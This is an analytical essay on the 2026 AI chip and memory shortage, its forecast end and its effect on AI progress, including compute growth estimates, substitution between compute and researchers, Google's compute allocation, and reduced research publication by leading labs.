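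These errors are unlikely to close the gap between 12 percent and 90 percent. But the gap doesn't establish that HBM was scarce. Hardly anyone except AI chip designers uses HBM or CoWoS, so the four companies would take most of both even if supply were plentiful. The shares do show that a designer could get more processor dies by outbidding phone makers for TSMC's existing production lines, whereas more HBM or packaging required new or converted capacity. There is a good deal of other evidence that HBM was scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reported in May that all three makers were effectively sold out, and that customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

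The *Explorer*'s quarterly figures show that packaging was the tighter of the two bottlenecks in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and the four designers' share of CoWoS fell to between 80 and 85 percent. Their share of HBM jumped in early 2025 and approached 100 percent in the second half of the year. Part of this rise came from US export controls, which removed Chinese buyers from the market, so it overstates how quickly the four companies' demand grew.

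Epoch AI found that HBM's share of the four companies' spending on chip components rose from 52 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 63 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Packaging's share fell from 19 to 15 percent, and the share for processor dies stayed at 13 or 14 percent. Allowing for uncertainty in the cost of HBM alone, its share was 48 to 56 percent in early 2024 and 60 to 67 percent in late 2025, so the increase is probably real. The two ranges overlap only if every cost estimate is wrong in the least favorable direction at once.

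Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that increase. Scarcity explains only some of the increase in HBM spending, because newer chips also carry more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, about twice as much as the earlier H200.

### Contracts and prices at the end of 2026

Since then AI companies have tried to secure memory years ahead. By July 2026 Samsung was moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Five large data center customers had signed for five years and five more were close to signing (Wang, 2026, *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028*). By October Micron had committed more than 75 percent of its 2027 output, much of it under contracts that require customers to pay even if they don't take delivery (Swain,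 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). SK Hynix had contracts with 14 customers for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

SK Hynix also said that, counting contracts still under discussion, its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, and that customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply. The second claim may overstate demand, because customers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need. These orders can disappear quickly once supply improves. Deposits and firm obligations to pay are better evidence of demand because they cost the buyer money.

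The clearest sign that memory is limiting the number of AI chips is that some customers, reportedly including Nvidia, have been moving from 12-layer stacks of HBM to 8-layer ones. SK Hynix said on its October call that these customers wanted to build more AI chips from a limited supply of memory. Ninety-six memory dies make eight 12-layer stacks or twelve 8-layer stacks, enough for 50% more chips, though each chip has a third less memory if the dies are the same. Newer dies hold more data, which makes up for a large part of the loss. SK Hynix is not a neutral source, but chip designers had been adding memory with every generation and would have little reason to return to shorter stacks if taller ones were easy to get. The change also shows that the limit is not rigid, since designers can make more chips from the same memory if they accept that each chip will be able to do less.

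DRAM prices rose quickly in the first half of 2026 and more slowly after that. In the second quarter alone, they went up by an average of 47 percent, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). The market research firm TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise by 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter. For 2027, it forecast increases of 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter, 3 to 8 percent in the second and at most 5 percent in each of the last two, as reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together, these increases would make ordinary DRAM 19 to 51 percent more expensive at the end of 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026.

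TrendForce expected HBM4, the newest generation, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, so a chip with 288 GB would contain about $7,000 to $12,700 worth of memory. High prices also limit the supply of AI chips, because a fixed budget buys fewer of them. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher component prices, according to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026). In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated that memory of all kinds would take 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, but TrendForce lowered its expectations for the memory market in November.

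Other buyers have borne much of the burden. The research firm IDC estimated in December that AI customers had reserved about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the flash memory that phones and computers use for storage. CSIS projects that data centers will use 70 percent of output in 2026, but that higher figure includes memory they have not reserved.

IDC expected phone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 1.09 billion in 2026 and 953 million in 2027. It expected PC shipments to fall to 255 million in 2026 and 227 million in 2027, the lowest since 2005. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that IDC expects the steepest fall in cheap phones, with sales of those under $200 dropping from 533 million to about 180 million in two years. AI companies can pay more for memory than the makers of cheap phones can, so the shortage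 has probably reduced the supply of AI chips less than its size suggests.

### When the shortage might end

Several new plants are due to open before the end of 2027. SK Hynix expected its M15X plant in South Korea, which makes HBM, to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and its first factory at Yongin was due to start up in 2027. Micron expected a plant in Singapore to begin adding to its HBM supply in 2027 (*Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2025). That plant assembles and tests stacks, so it will not increase the number of DRAM wafers. Micron's new factory in Idaho should produce its first wafers in mid-2027 (MarketBeat, 2025), but the company's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, has warned that a new plant's output becomes meaningful only a few quarters after it starts. On that timing, the Idaho factory would make little difference before 2028.

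IDC has pushed back its forecast for the end of the shortage. In February, IDC (2026) thought supply problems would probably last well into 2027. In June, its *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026) forecast no meaningful relief before the end of 2027. In December, IDC did not expect relief until the second half of 2028.

TrendForce is more optimistic. It expects ordinary DRAM prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and start falling in the first quarter of 2028, with NAND possibly falling a year earlier, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). The longest forecast is from Simon Chen, chairman of Adata, which sells memory products. James (2026) reported in July that Chen expected the DRAM shortage to last another ten years, in *Adata chairman says DRAM shortage will last another 10 years*.

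| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected course of the shortage | Sells memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | November 2026 | Prices stabilize around mid-2027 | No |
| TrendForce | November 2026 | DRAM prices level off in late 2027 and fall from early 2028 | No |
| IDC | December 2026 | Relief in the second half of 2028 | No |
| Samsung | July 2026 | Worse in 2027, lasting through 2028 | Yes |
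| Micron | October 2026 | Much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, with no end in sight | Yes |
| SK Hynix | October 2026 | Lasts through 2030 | Yes |
| Adata's chairman | July 2026 | Lasts another ten years | Yes |

The sellers give later dates than the research firms, which benefits them because a cloud company that believes memory will be scarce until 2030 is more willing to sign a five-year contract at a high price. But the sellers also see their customers' orders and know their own building plans, and IDC has moved toward their view over the year. The rows also measure somewhat different things. Prices can stop rising while memory remains scarce and expensive, so Counterpoint and IDC may both be right.

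TrendForce's date depends on both demand and new factories. According to 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026), some cloud companies began to cut their orders for server memory in the last quarter of 2026, but others quickly took the memory they had given up. すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) explains that the fall in 2028 follows if growth in server shipments slows while supply keeps expanding. If AI companies keep increasing their orders at the current rate, the later dates become more plausible. No forecaster in the table expects the shortage to end before the middle of 2027, when Lifland and colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher might already be close.

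### Whether something else will become scarce

Hassabis said in January that the scarce item would probably be something else tomorrow, which describes the two years before he spoke quite well. Packaging held back AI chips first, and TSMC dealt with it fairly quickly. By estimates that Epoch AI used, TSMC's monthly capacity for CoWoS packaging more than quadrupled, from between 13,000 and 16,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025. Memory then became the tighter limit and has remained so for longer. Nearly a year after Hassabis's remark, it was still the component that buyers were most anxious to secure. Memory makers can't expand supply that much in two years if their factories take several years to build.

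Electricity already seems to limit some companies more than memory does. TechSpot reports that data center operators have in some cases secured chips before they had the power or the buildings to use them. More memory would not immediately give those operators more working AI chips. But SK Hynix's chief financial officer, Woo Hyun Kim, forecast that in 2027 the power capacity secured by cloud companies would more than double while their capital spending grew by over 60 percent. If he is right, power will become easier to get relative to equipment. His company has a stake in that forecast, because it sells such equipment and customers without electricity have less use for it.

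Processor dies are more likely to replace memory as the main limit on AI chip supply over the next few years. Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, and Epoch AI expects AI to take a growing share of advanced production lines, where AI chip designers have so far been able to outbid phone and PC makers. The memory shortage could delay this problem a little, because fewer phones would be built and they would need fewer processors. But IDC expects Apple's shipments, which use many of the most advanced dies, to fall by only 2.8 percent in 2027. Most of the lost phones are Android models, and the cheap ones generally use older processes, so losing them would free little of the capacity that AI chips need.

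## Whether scarce computing power has slowed AI progress

The memory shortage has limited AI chip production, but the global supply of compute still grew quickly in 2026, and the best models kept setting records. Whether they would have improved faster with more chips depends largely on how well laboratories can compensate for having fewer, and the main attempt to measure this produced two opposite results.

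### How fast compute has grown

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The calculation leaves out memory, so the totals can understate the effect of a memory shortage. If a designer switches to shorter memory stacks to build more chips, the total goes up even though each chip can serve fewer users.

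An earlier estimate, Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, gave growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Despite the title, Epoch AI fitted this trend, like the later one, to quarterly sales rather than to the total number of chips in the world. The two estimates differ mainly because the earlier one starts in 2022 and so includes the surge of 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for the H100. Sales rose from about 90,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 530,000 a year later, about four-fifths of which came from H100s. So the change from seven months to nine doesn't mean that growth slowed during 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025.

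Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests that this may reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had recently begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had not recorded any sales of them by July. It does not attribute either this or the slowdown after 2023 to memory.

A rough calculation suggests that budgets could account for much of the trend without any shortage. The largest cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Together, these imply growth of about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3), a little less than Epoch AI found. But the companies might have spent more if they could have bought more chips, so a memory shortage could still have had an effect.

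Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, doubled the compute it shipped between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That was more than OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, which was about 1.7 million. The number of chips Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 percent, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. Each TPU contains HBM, so Google and its suppliers obtained much more of it during a shortage. Other chip designers may have received less as a result, and one quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

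Suppose sales would have kept growing 3.3-fold a year with plentiful memory, but the shortage cut growth to 2.5-fold. After two years, quarterly sales would be 10.9 times their starting level on the faster path and 6.3 times on the slower one. Sales on the slower path would reach 10.9 times their starting level about seven months late. The total stock of chips would be only about four months behind, because it includes chips bought before growth slowed. Both estimates probably overstate the delay caused by the memory shortage, since the gap between the two growth rates comes largely from the surge of 2023.

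The leading laboratories have also increased their compute faster than the world has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, as its data centers grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts of power. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could grow by taking a larger share. In an example from Epoch AI, the top two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. They would have about 80 percent within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the industry could make chips.

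Until then, a shortage mostly makes compute more expensive for them. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. By the third quarter Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, and its compute spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. When prices are rising, some of that growth goes toward higher prices rather than more chips.

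### Getting more work out of the same memory

Engineers can partly make up for scarce memory by using it more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) illustrates the main techniques with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Kimi has a trillion parameters, and Epoch AI assumes it runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which together have 13.4 TB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and can read 576 TB per second from it.

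The simplest technique is to store each parameter less precisely. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, Kimi takes up 2,000 GB, and the rack needs about 3.5 milliseconds to read it once. At 4 bits, Kimi takes up 500 GB and the rack needs about 0.9 milliseconds, so the model uses a quarter of the memory and bandwidth. The rounding can make answers slightly worse.

Another is to shrink the KV cache, the running record of each conversation. Kimi stores a compressed version of each entry and calculates with it directly. This roughly triples or quadruples the computation needed for the step called attention, but chips have computing power to spare while data loads from memory. The cache then takes up about 280 MB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and about 4.5 GB for one of 128,000.

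Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. If they are right, the chips produce several tokens while reading the large model's parameters only once. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of writing an answer. The overall gain is 1.6-fold to twofold, because the technique doesn't help with reading the user's text.

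Many models also activate only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi uses about 32 billion of its trillion, a selection that depends on the text. This design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces calculation but does much less to reduce the demand on memory. The chips still have to hold the whole model, since the next token may need any part of it. They can skip reading some parameters when the rack serves fewer than about 100 users, but with more users than that, the conversations together need almost all of them. A mixture of experts therefore helps a company that is short of processors more than one that is short of HBM.

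Long conversations use up much of what these techniques save. Epoch AI estimated that the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if it contained 128,000. Coding agents often work with long texts, so their growth shifts demand toward longer requests. SemiAnalysis, in its work on testing chips with agents, describes how companies can move idle caches from HBM to ordinary DRAM or solid-state drives. This frees HBM but uses other kinds of memory that are also in short supply.

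Newer chips have substantially increased the number of AI agents that a given amount of compute can run. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for a chip's memory and its links to other chips as well as its calculating speed. Li used this index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could run about 1.8 times as many agents. In a benchmark reported by the news site Forkast, Nvidia's GB300 ran about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200.

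So the slowdown in compute sales understates what the world's chips can do, but demand has grown too. In May, Epoch AI estimated that token use by people and companies was rising about tenfold a year. That figure includes both large and small models, and many of the extra tokens probably come from small ones that need little memory. Even so, Anthropic had already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours.

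These savings also help research, particularly reinforcement learning, but they do less for training on large amounts of text.

### Whether research can do without chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose compute becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies then use about 20 percent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2, and the two inputs are substitutes. If they use only 5 percent more, the elasticity is 0.5, and the inputs are complements, meaning each is of limited use without the other.

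A standard formula links research output to compute (C) and research labor (L):

output = (½ × C^r + ½ × L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

The halves mean that both inputs matter equally at the start. Setting compute, labor and output to 1 and then changing the inputs gives the following results:

| Change | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the compute, same labor | Output falls by 27 percent | Output falls by 33 percent |
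| Extra labor needed to make up for losing half the compute | 67 percent | No amount is enough |
| Same compute, 1,000 times the labor | Output rises 266-fold | Output doubles |

In the short run a laboratory can't hire many more good researchers, so a shortage of chips reduces its output by about a quarter to a third whether the elasticity is high or low. The elasticity matters much more once AI can do research. With an elasticity of 2, a thousandfold increase in automated researchers would easily overcome a shortage of chips, but with an elasticity of 0.5 they would run out of useful things to do without more experiments. Forecasts of very rapid automated research depend on an elasticity closer to 2. Automated researchers also run on chips, so a laboratory would have to take some compute away from experiments to use them.

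Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared research compute per researcher with the relative price of the two. Compute became much cheaper while researchers' pay rose, and the companies used far more compute per researcher. Their first specification uses these data without adjustment and gives an elasticity well above 1, which would make compute and researchers substitutes.

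Their second specification measures compute by how many experiments near the size of the best current models it can run. The largest models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive. Companies did not respond by running fewer experiments and relying more on researchers. The estimated elasticity is close to zero, which makes compute and researchers strong complements.

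The two specifications disagree because they make different assumptions about what a useful experiment is. The first result is closer to the truth if researchers can learn what they need from small models, since falling prices then let them run more and more experiments. The second is closer if ideas often work in small models and fail in large ones, as Hassabis told Stebbings they do. The data can't settle which is right. They cover only four companies over eleven years, and those companies may have bought more compute because investors believed in larger models, regardless of the price of chips or researchers.

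Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic attributes much of the company's acceleration to additional compute, which somewhat supports the view that experiments matter a great deal. But it doesn't measure how well researchers would have coped with less compute. A better test would be to randomly give some research teams more chips than others and compare how much they achieve. Laboratories could do this internally, although they might not publish the results.

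### How Google divides its chips

A laboratory can also be short of chips because its parent company uses them elsewhere. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than any other company. According to Epoch AI, this came to about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 4 million were already running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Gemini for business customers. Google DeepMind shares the other half with services such as video recommendation.

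Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly less than half of Google's total computing power, including what is used to serve its models through the cloud business. That would be a little under 2 million H100-equivalents, about as much as OpenAI had. So DeepMind may have had no clear advantage in compute over OpenAI, even though DeepMind has the richest parent and OpenAI rents its chips.

On 7 August 2026, two days after Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, four SemiAnalysis analysts wrote that the Gemini team and Google Cloud had long fought over compute and that Google Cloud had won. 博阳 (2026) reported their argument in *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸* for Tencent's news site. The analysts thought Gemini had fallen far behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and blamed very inefficient allocation of compute and the loss of researchers who specialized in reinforcement learning. They also thought Google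 did not believe strongly enough in AI systems that improve themselves.

Some of the chips DeepMind could have used go to its competitors. In April, Anthropic signed a deal with Google for several gigawatts of additional capacity. Google also helps customers find places to put its TPU chips. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google has promised to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion in September 2025. Dina describes these guarantees as Google's way of selling TPUs.

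Sundar Pichai gave a different account in an October interview with Kantrowitz. He said that DeepMind's frontier research had first claim on Google's compute and that this could limit Google Cloud's sales in the near term, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He also said that Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead.

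Both accounts may be partly true. Google could have changed its priorities after the summer, or it could protect DeepMind's largest training runs while leaving researchers with smaller projects short of chips. If Google has promised capacity to customers years in advance, it can't take that capacity back quickly. Both sides also have a stake in the dispute, because Pichai has to reassure researchers who might leave, and SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and had predicted Gemini's decline in July. Neither account gives the number of TPUs that DeepMind's researchers requested but did not get.

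If SemiAnalysis is right, more memory might not have solved DeepMind's problem, since Google could have sold the additional TPUs too. Scarcity still plays a part, because it increases the revenue Google gives up for each TPU it keeps for research. But the sales may not have slowed the field as a whole, since Anthropic also does AI research and may put the TPUs to equal or better use.

Some of Google's researchers may get their chips the same way. Jeff Dean, who had co-led Gemini, left in August to found a laboratory called Discovery Loop. SemiAnalysis compared his departure with David Silver's in November 2025. It said such researchers leave Google, raise billions of dollars from outside investors and Google's venture fund, and spend the money on Nvidia chips rented from Google Cloud.

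### What the models achieved in 2026

The best models improved a great deal in 2026 despite all this. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, models reached 94 percent by September. Benjamin Todd, a writer more optimistic than most about AI progress, recalled in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that he had predicted 32 percent by the end of the year.

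The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score and gives a better idea of the pace. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 160 in April 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record and more than the earlier trend would have predicted, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is six points in the first five months and 14 in the next seven. (Epoch AI changed its method for calculating the index in between, but this moved the scores of strong models by only about one point on average.)

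The models still have clear weaknesses at ordinary work. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that it tested six models in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

Progress also sped up as compute growth slowed. The best score on the index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024. Growth in compute sales had dropped from sixfold to 2.5-fold shortly before that. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with more use of reinforcement learning. Companies were also putting to use the many chips they had bought in 2023, which makes it less surprising that progress sped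 up while sales growth slowed.

The shortage may have slowed progress even if progress was very fast, because laboratories might have achieved more with more chips. Suppose that each year better algorithms let laboratories do three times as much with the same compute. A laboratory whose compute also grows 2.5-fold can do 7.5 times as much after a year, and one whose compute grows 3.3-fold can do 9.9 times as much. The first laboratory reaches the 9.9-fold level less than two months after the second. Nobody could find a delay of that size in benchmark scores, which jump whenever a company releases a new model.

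This example assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate however many chips researchers have. If Hassabis is right that researchers with fewer chips find fewer improvements, the delay is longer than two months and grows as untested ideas pile up. But scarcity also gives engineers a strong reason to look for savings like those in Kimi, some of which would help even if chips were plentiful.

The benchmark records also come from the companies best able to pay for scarce chips. Universities and smaller companies can't outbid Anthropic for a data center, and the lack of the experiments they couldn't run doesn't affect the best score on any index until someone else needs the results.

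The effect of the 2026 shortage may also take time to appear. A chip can take a few months to go from sale to use in a data center, and a laboratory must then train and test a model before releasing it. The models that set records in November 2026 relied partly on chips that companies bought in 2025, before memory prices rose most steeply. If the shortage has slowed the leading laboratories, the effect is more likely to appear in the models they release in 2027.

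## Whether keeping research private slows progress

A laboratory short of chips can save some by reading what others have already tried. Hassabis regretted that companies now share less of their research, though he understood why. Staff at leading laboratories told Albergotti that secrecy hardly matters because people change employers so often. Neither he nor they estimated how much secrecy slows progress. A simple calculation suggests that delays matter less than whether private ideas ever reach other laboratories, and the evidence on whether they do is mostly indirect.

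### How the leading laboratories came to publish less

Three groups took the main steps toward ChatGPT. University researchers published the attention technique in 2014, in a paper on machine translation. A team at Google designed the transformer around it and published the design in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later.

In March 2023 OpenAI stopped publishing such details about its best model. Its technical report on GPT-4 gave many test results but left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. When it released the reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

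Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules under Hassabis. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the laboratory had toughened its internal review and put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Researchers found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in a product or reveal a commercially valuable technique. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. One of its researchers told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now" (Xataka On, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

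Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, argued in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that the rules would hinder technological advances. Her example was AlphaFold, which she doubted DeepMind would release so readily under the new rules. The transformer is a better example than AlphaFold, because the embargo applied to generative AI, where Google's rivals could use the results against it.

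DeepMind had begun publishing fewer papers before the newspaper's report. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They found some evidence that output fell broadly between 2023 and 2024, and particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. They thought DeepMind's drop also reflected its shift from pure research to building Gemini. Researchers who move to product work write fewer papers even if no reviewer blocks publication.

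A drop at DeepMind matters more than one elsewhere. Between January 2020 and March 2025, other researchers cited its generative AI papers about 69,000 times, more than they cited papers from the top four universities in the study combined.

### What companies still disclose

The total number of AI preprints posted each month rose from about 1,000 in early 2021 to more than 4,000 by mid-2025, according to *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), but collaboration between universities and companies grew no faster than that total.

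Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share with at least one author from industry has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. But the conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so companies could be publishing more papers even as their share shrinks. Since 2018, industry papers have also tended to document their code, data and experiments better than academic ones. To explain this, Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an edge, which fits Hassabis's complaint.

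The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. Part of the fall came from making several criteria stricter and adding four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four companies, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

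The index also covers many topics with little connection to research ideas, such as energy use and AI's effects on society. Its section on the models themselves is more relevant. Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney all scored zero in that section, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) noted that Meta, once the index's top scorer, published no technical report for Llama 4.

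The pullback continued in 2026. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems. In June, The Information reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was urging academics to publish more openly in response to the frontier companies' retreat. Google still released the weights of a model called DiffusionGemma, and OpenAI published detailed figures on how its researchers used coding agents, though those figures describe how much work the agents do rather than how to train a better one.

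### A model of leaking ideas

Suppose four laboratories each find six useful ideas a year, all different. If they publish everything immediately, each has 24 new ideas to use every year. Suppose instead that they keep their ideas private, but each idea leaks after six months. That is about how long Hassabis thought developers of open models need to rebuild what the leaders have done. Each laboratory is then always missing its three rivals' last six months of work, which is nine ideas (3 × 6 × ½).

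| What happens to the ideas | Known to each laboratory after one year | After five years | Gain in each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are published at once | 24 | 120 | 24 |
| All leak after six months | 15 | 111 | 24 |
| Half leak after six months and half never do | 10.5 | 70.5 | 15 |
| None ever leak | 6 | 30 | 6 |

When everything leaks, each laboratory stays nine ideas, or about four and a half months, behind where open publication would have put it. The staff described this situation to Albergotti, and if they are right that everything gets out, secrecy does little to slow progress. When half of the ideas stay hidden, each laboratory learns only nine of its rivals' 18 ideas a year, and the gap keeps growing.

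The table doesn't account for how ideas build on one another. Suppose an advance requires four steps, and each step takes three months for anyone who knows the previous one. With open publication, the advance is finished in 12 months, no matter who does each step. If a different laboratory does each step and each result takes six months to leak, the same advance takes 30 months. A laboratory that can do all four steps itself still needs only 12. Secrecy therefore slows advances most when each group starts from another group's paper, as happened in the advance from attention to the transformer to GPT.

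Laboratories also duplicate each other's work when they can't see it. Suppose each laboratory finds six ideas a year, two of which one other laboratory also finds. The four laboratories then find 20 different ideas a year instead of 24. If half the ideas a laboratory doesn't find itself never leak to it, it gains 13 a year, including its own six, rather than 15. With open publication, the slower laboratory could have dropped the work and tried something else.

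However, secrecy may encourage companies to invest more, because they keep more of the benefit. If half of the ideas never leak, each laboratory would have to find 9.6 ideas a year instead of six to match an open field, and finding 60 percent more ideas would probably cost well over 60 percent more. But if every idea leaks after six months, finding 10 percent more would put the laboratories ahead of an open field in a little over four years.

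The model also shows why Hassabis could regret the change and still go along with it. If three laboratories publish and the fourth doesn't, the fourth knows all 24 of the year's ideas and the others know 18. If the fourth published too, it would lose this lead, because all four would know the same 24 ideas.

### Evidence from genes and patents

Economists have studied secrecy and delayed disclosure in other fields. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams examined human genes that the company Celera sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Celera could restrict the use of its data on a gene until the public project sequenced that gene again, which took up to two years. Williams found that these restrictions reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by 20 to 30 percent, and that the loss persisted after the restrictions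 ended.

This suggests that a short delay can cause a longer setback. But researchers who avoided Celera's genes could work on others, so the loss to genetics as a whole was probably smaller. AI laboratories may also return to a technique sooner once it leaks, because they all want the same thing from it.

Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, in *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2023), studied a 1999 American law that made most patent applications public about two years earlier. Inventors then built on each other's patents sooner and more often, and the number of very similar patents fell, which suggests less duplicated work. Companies that the law exposed to more disclosure also spent more on research.

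That last result weakens the argument that secrecy encourages investment, though it may not apply to AI. A patent holder can sue anyone who copies the invention. OpenAI has no comparable protection for most of what it would reveal by publishing a training method, so it would lose more by disclosing early.

### What people take with them

The laboratory staff are right that researchers change employers often. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, after Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his team back from the startup Character.AI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed John Jumper to Anthropic.

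Axios points out that researchers who change employers bring more than a paper or a piece of code could. They have run enormous experiments and have a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. They also remember many of the failed variations that a published method rarely includes, so their move can spread more of this knowledge than publication would.

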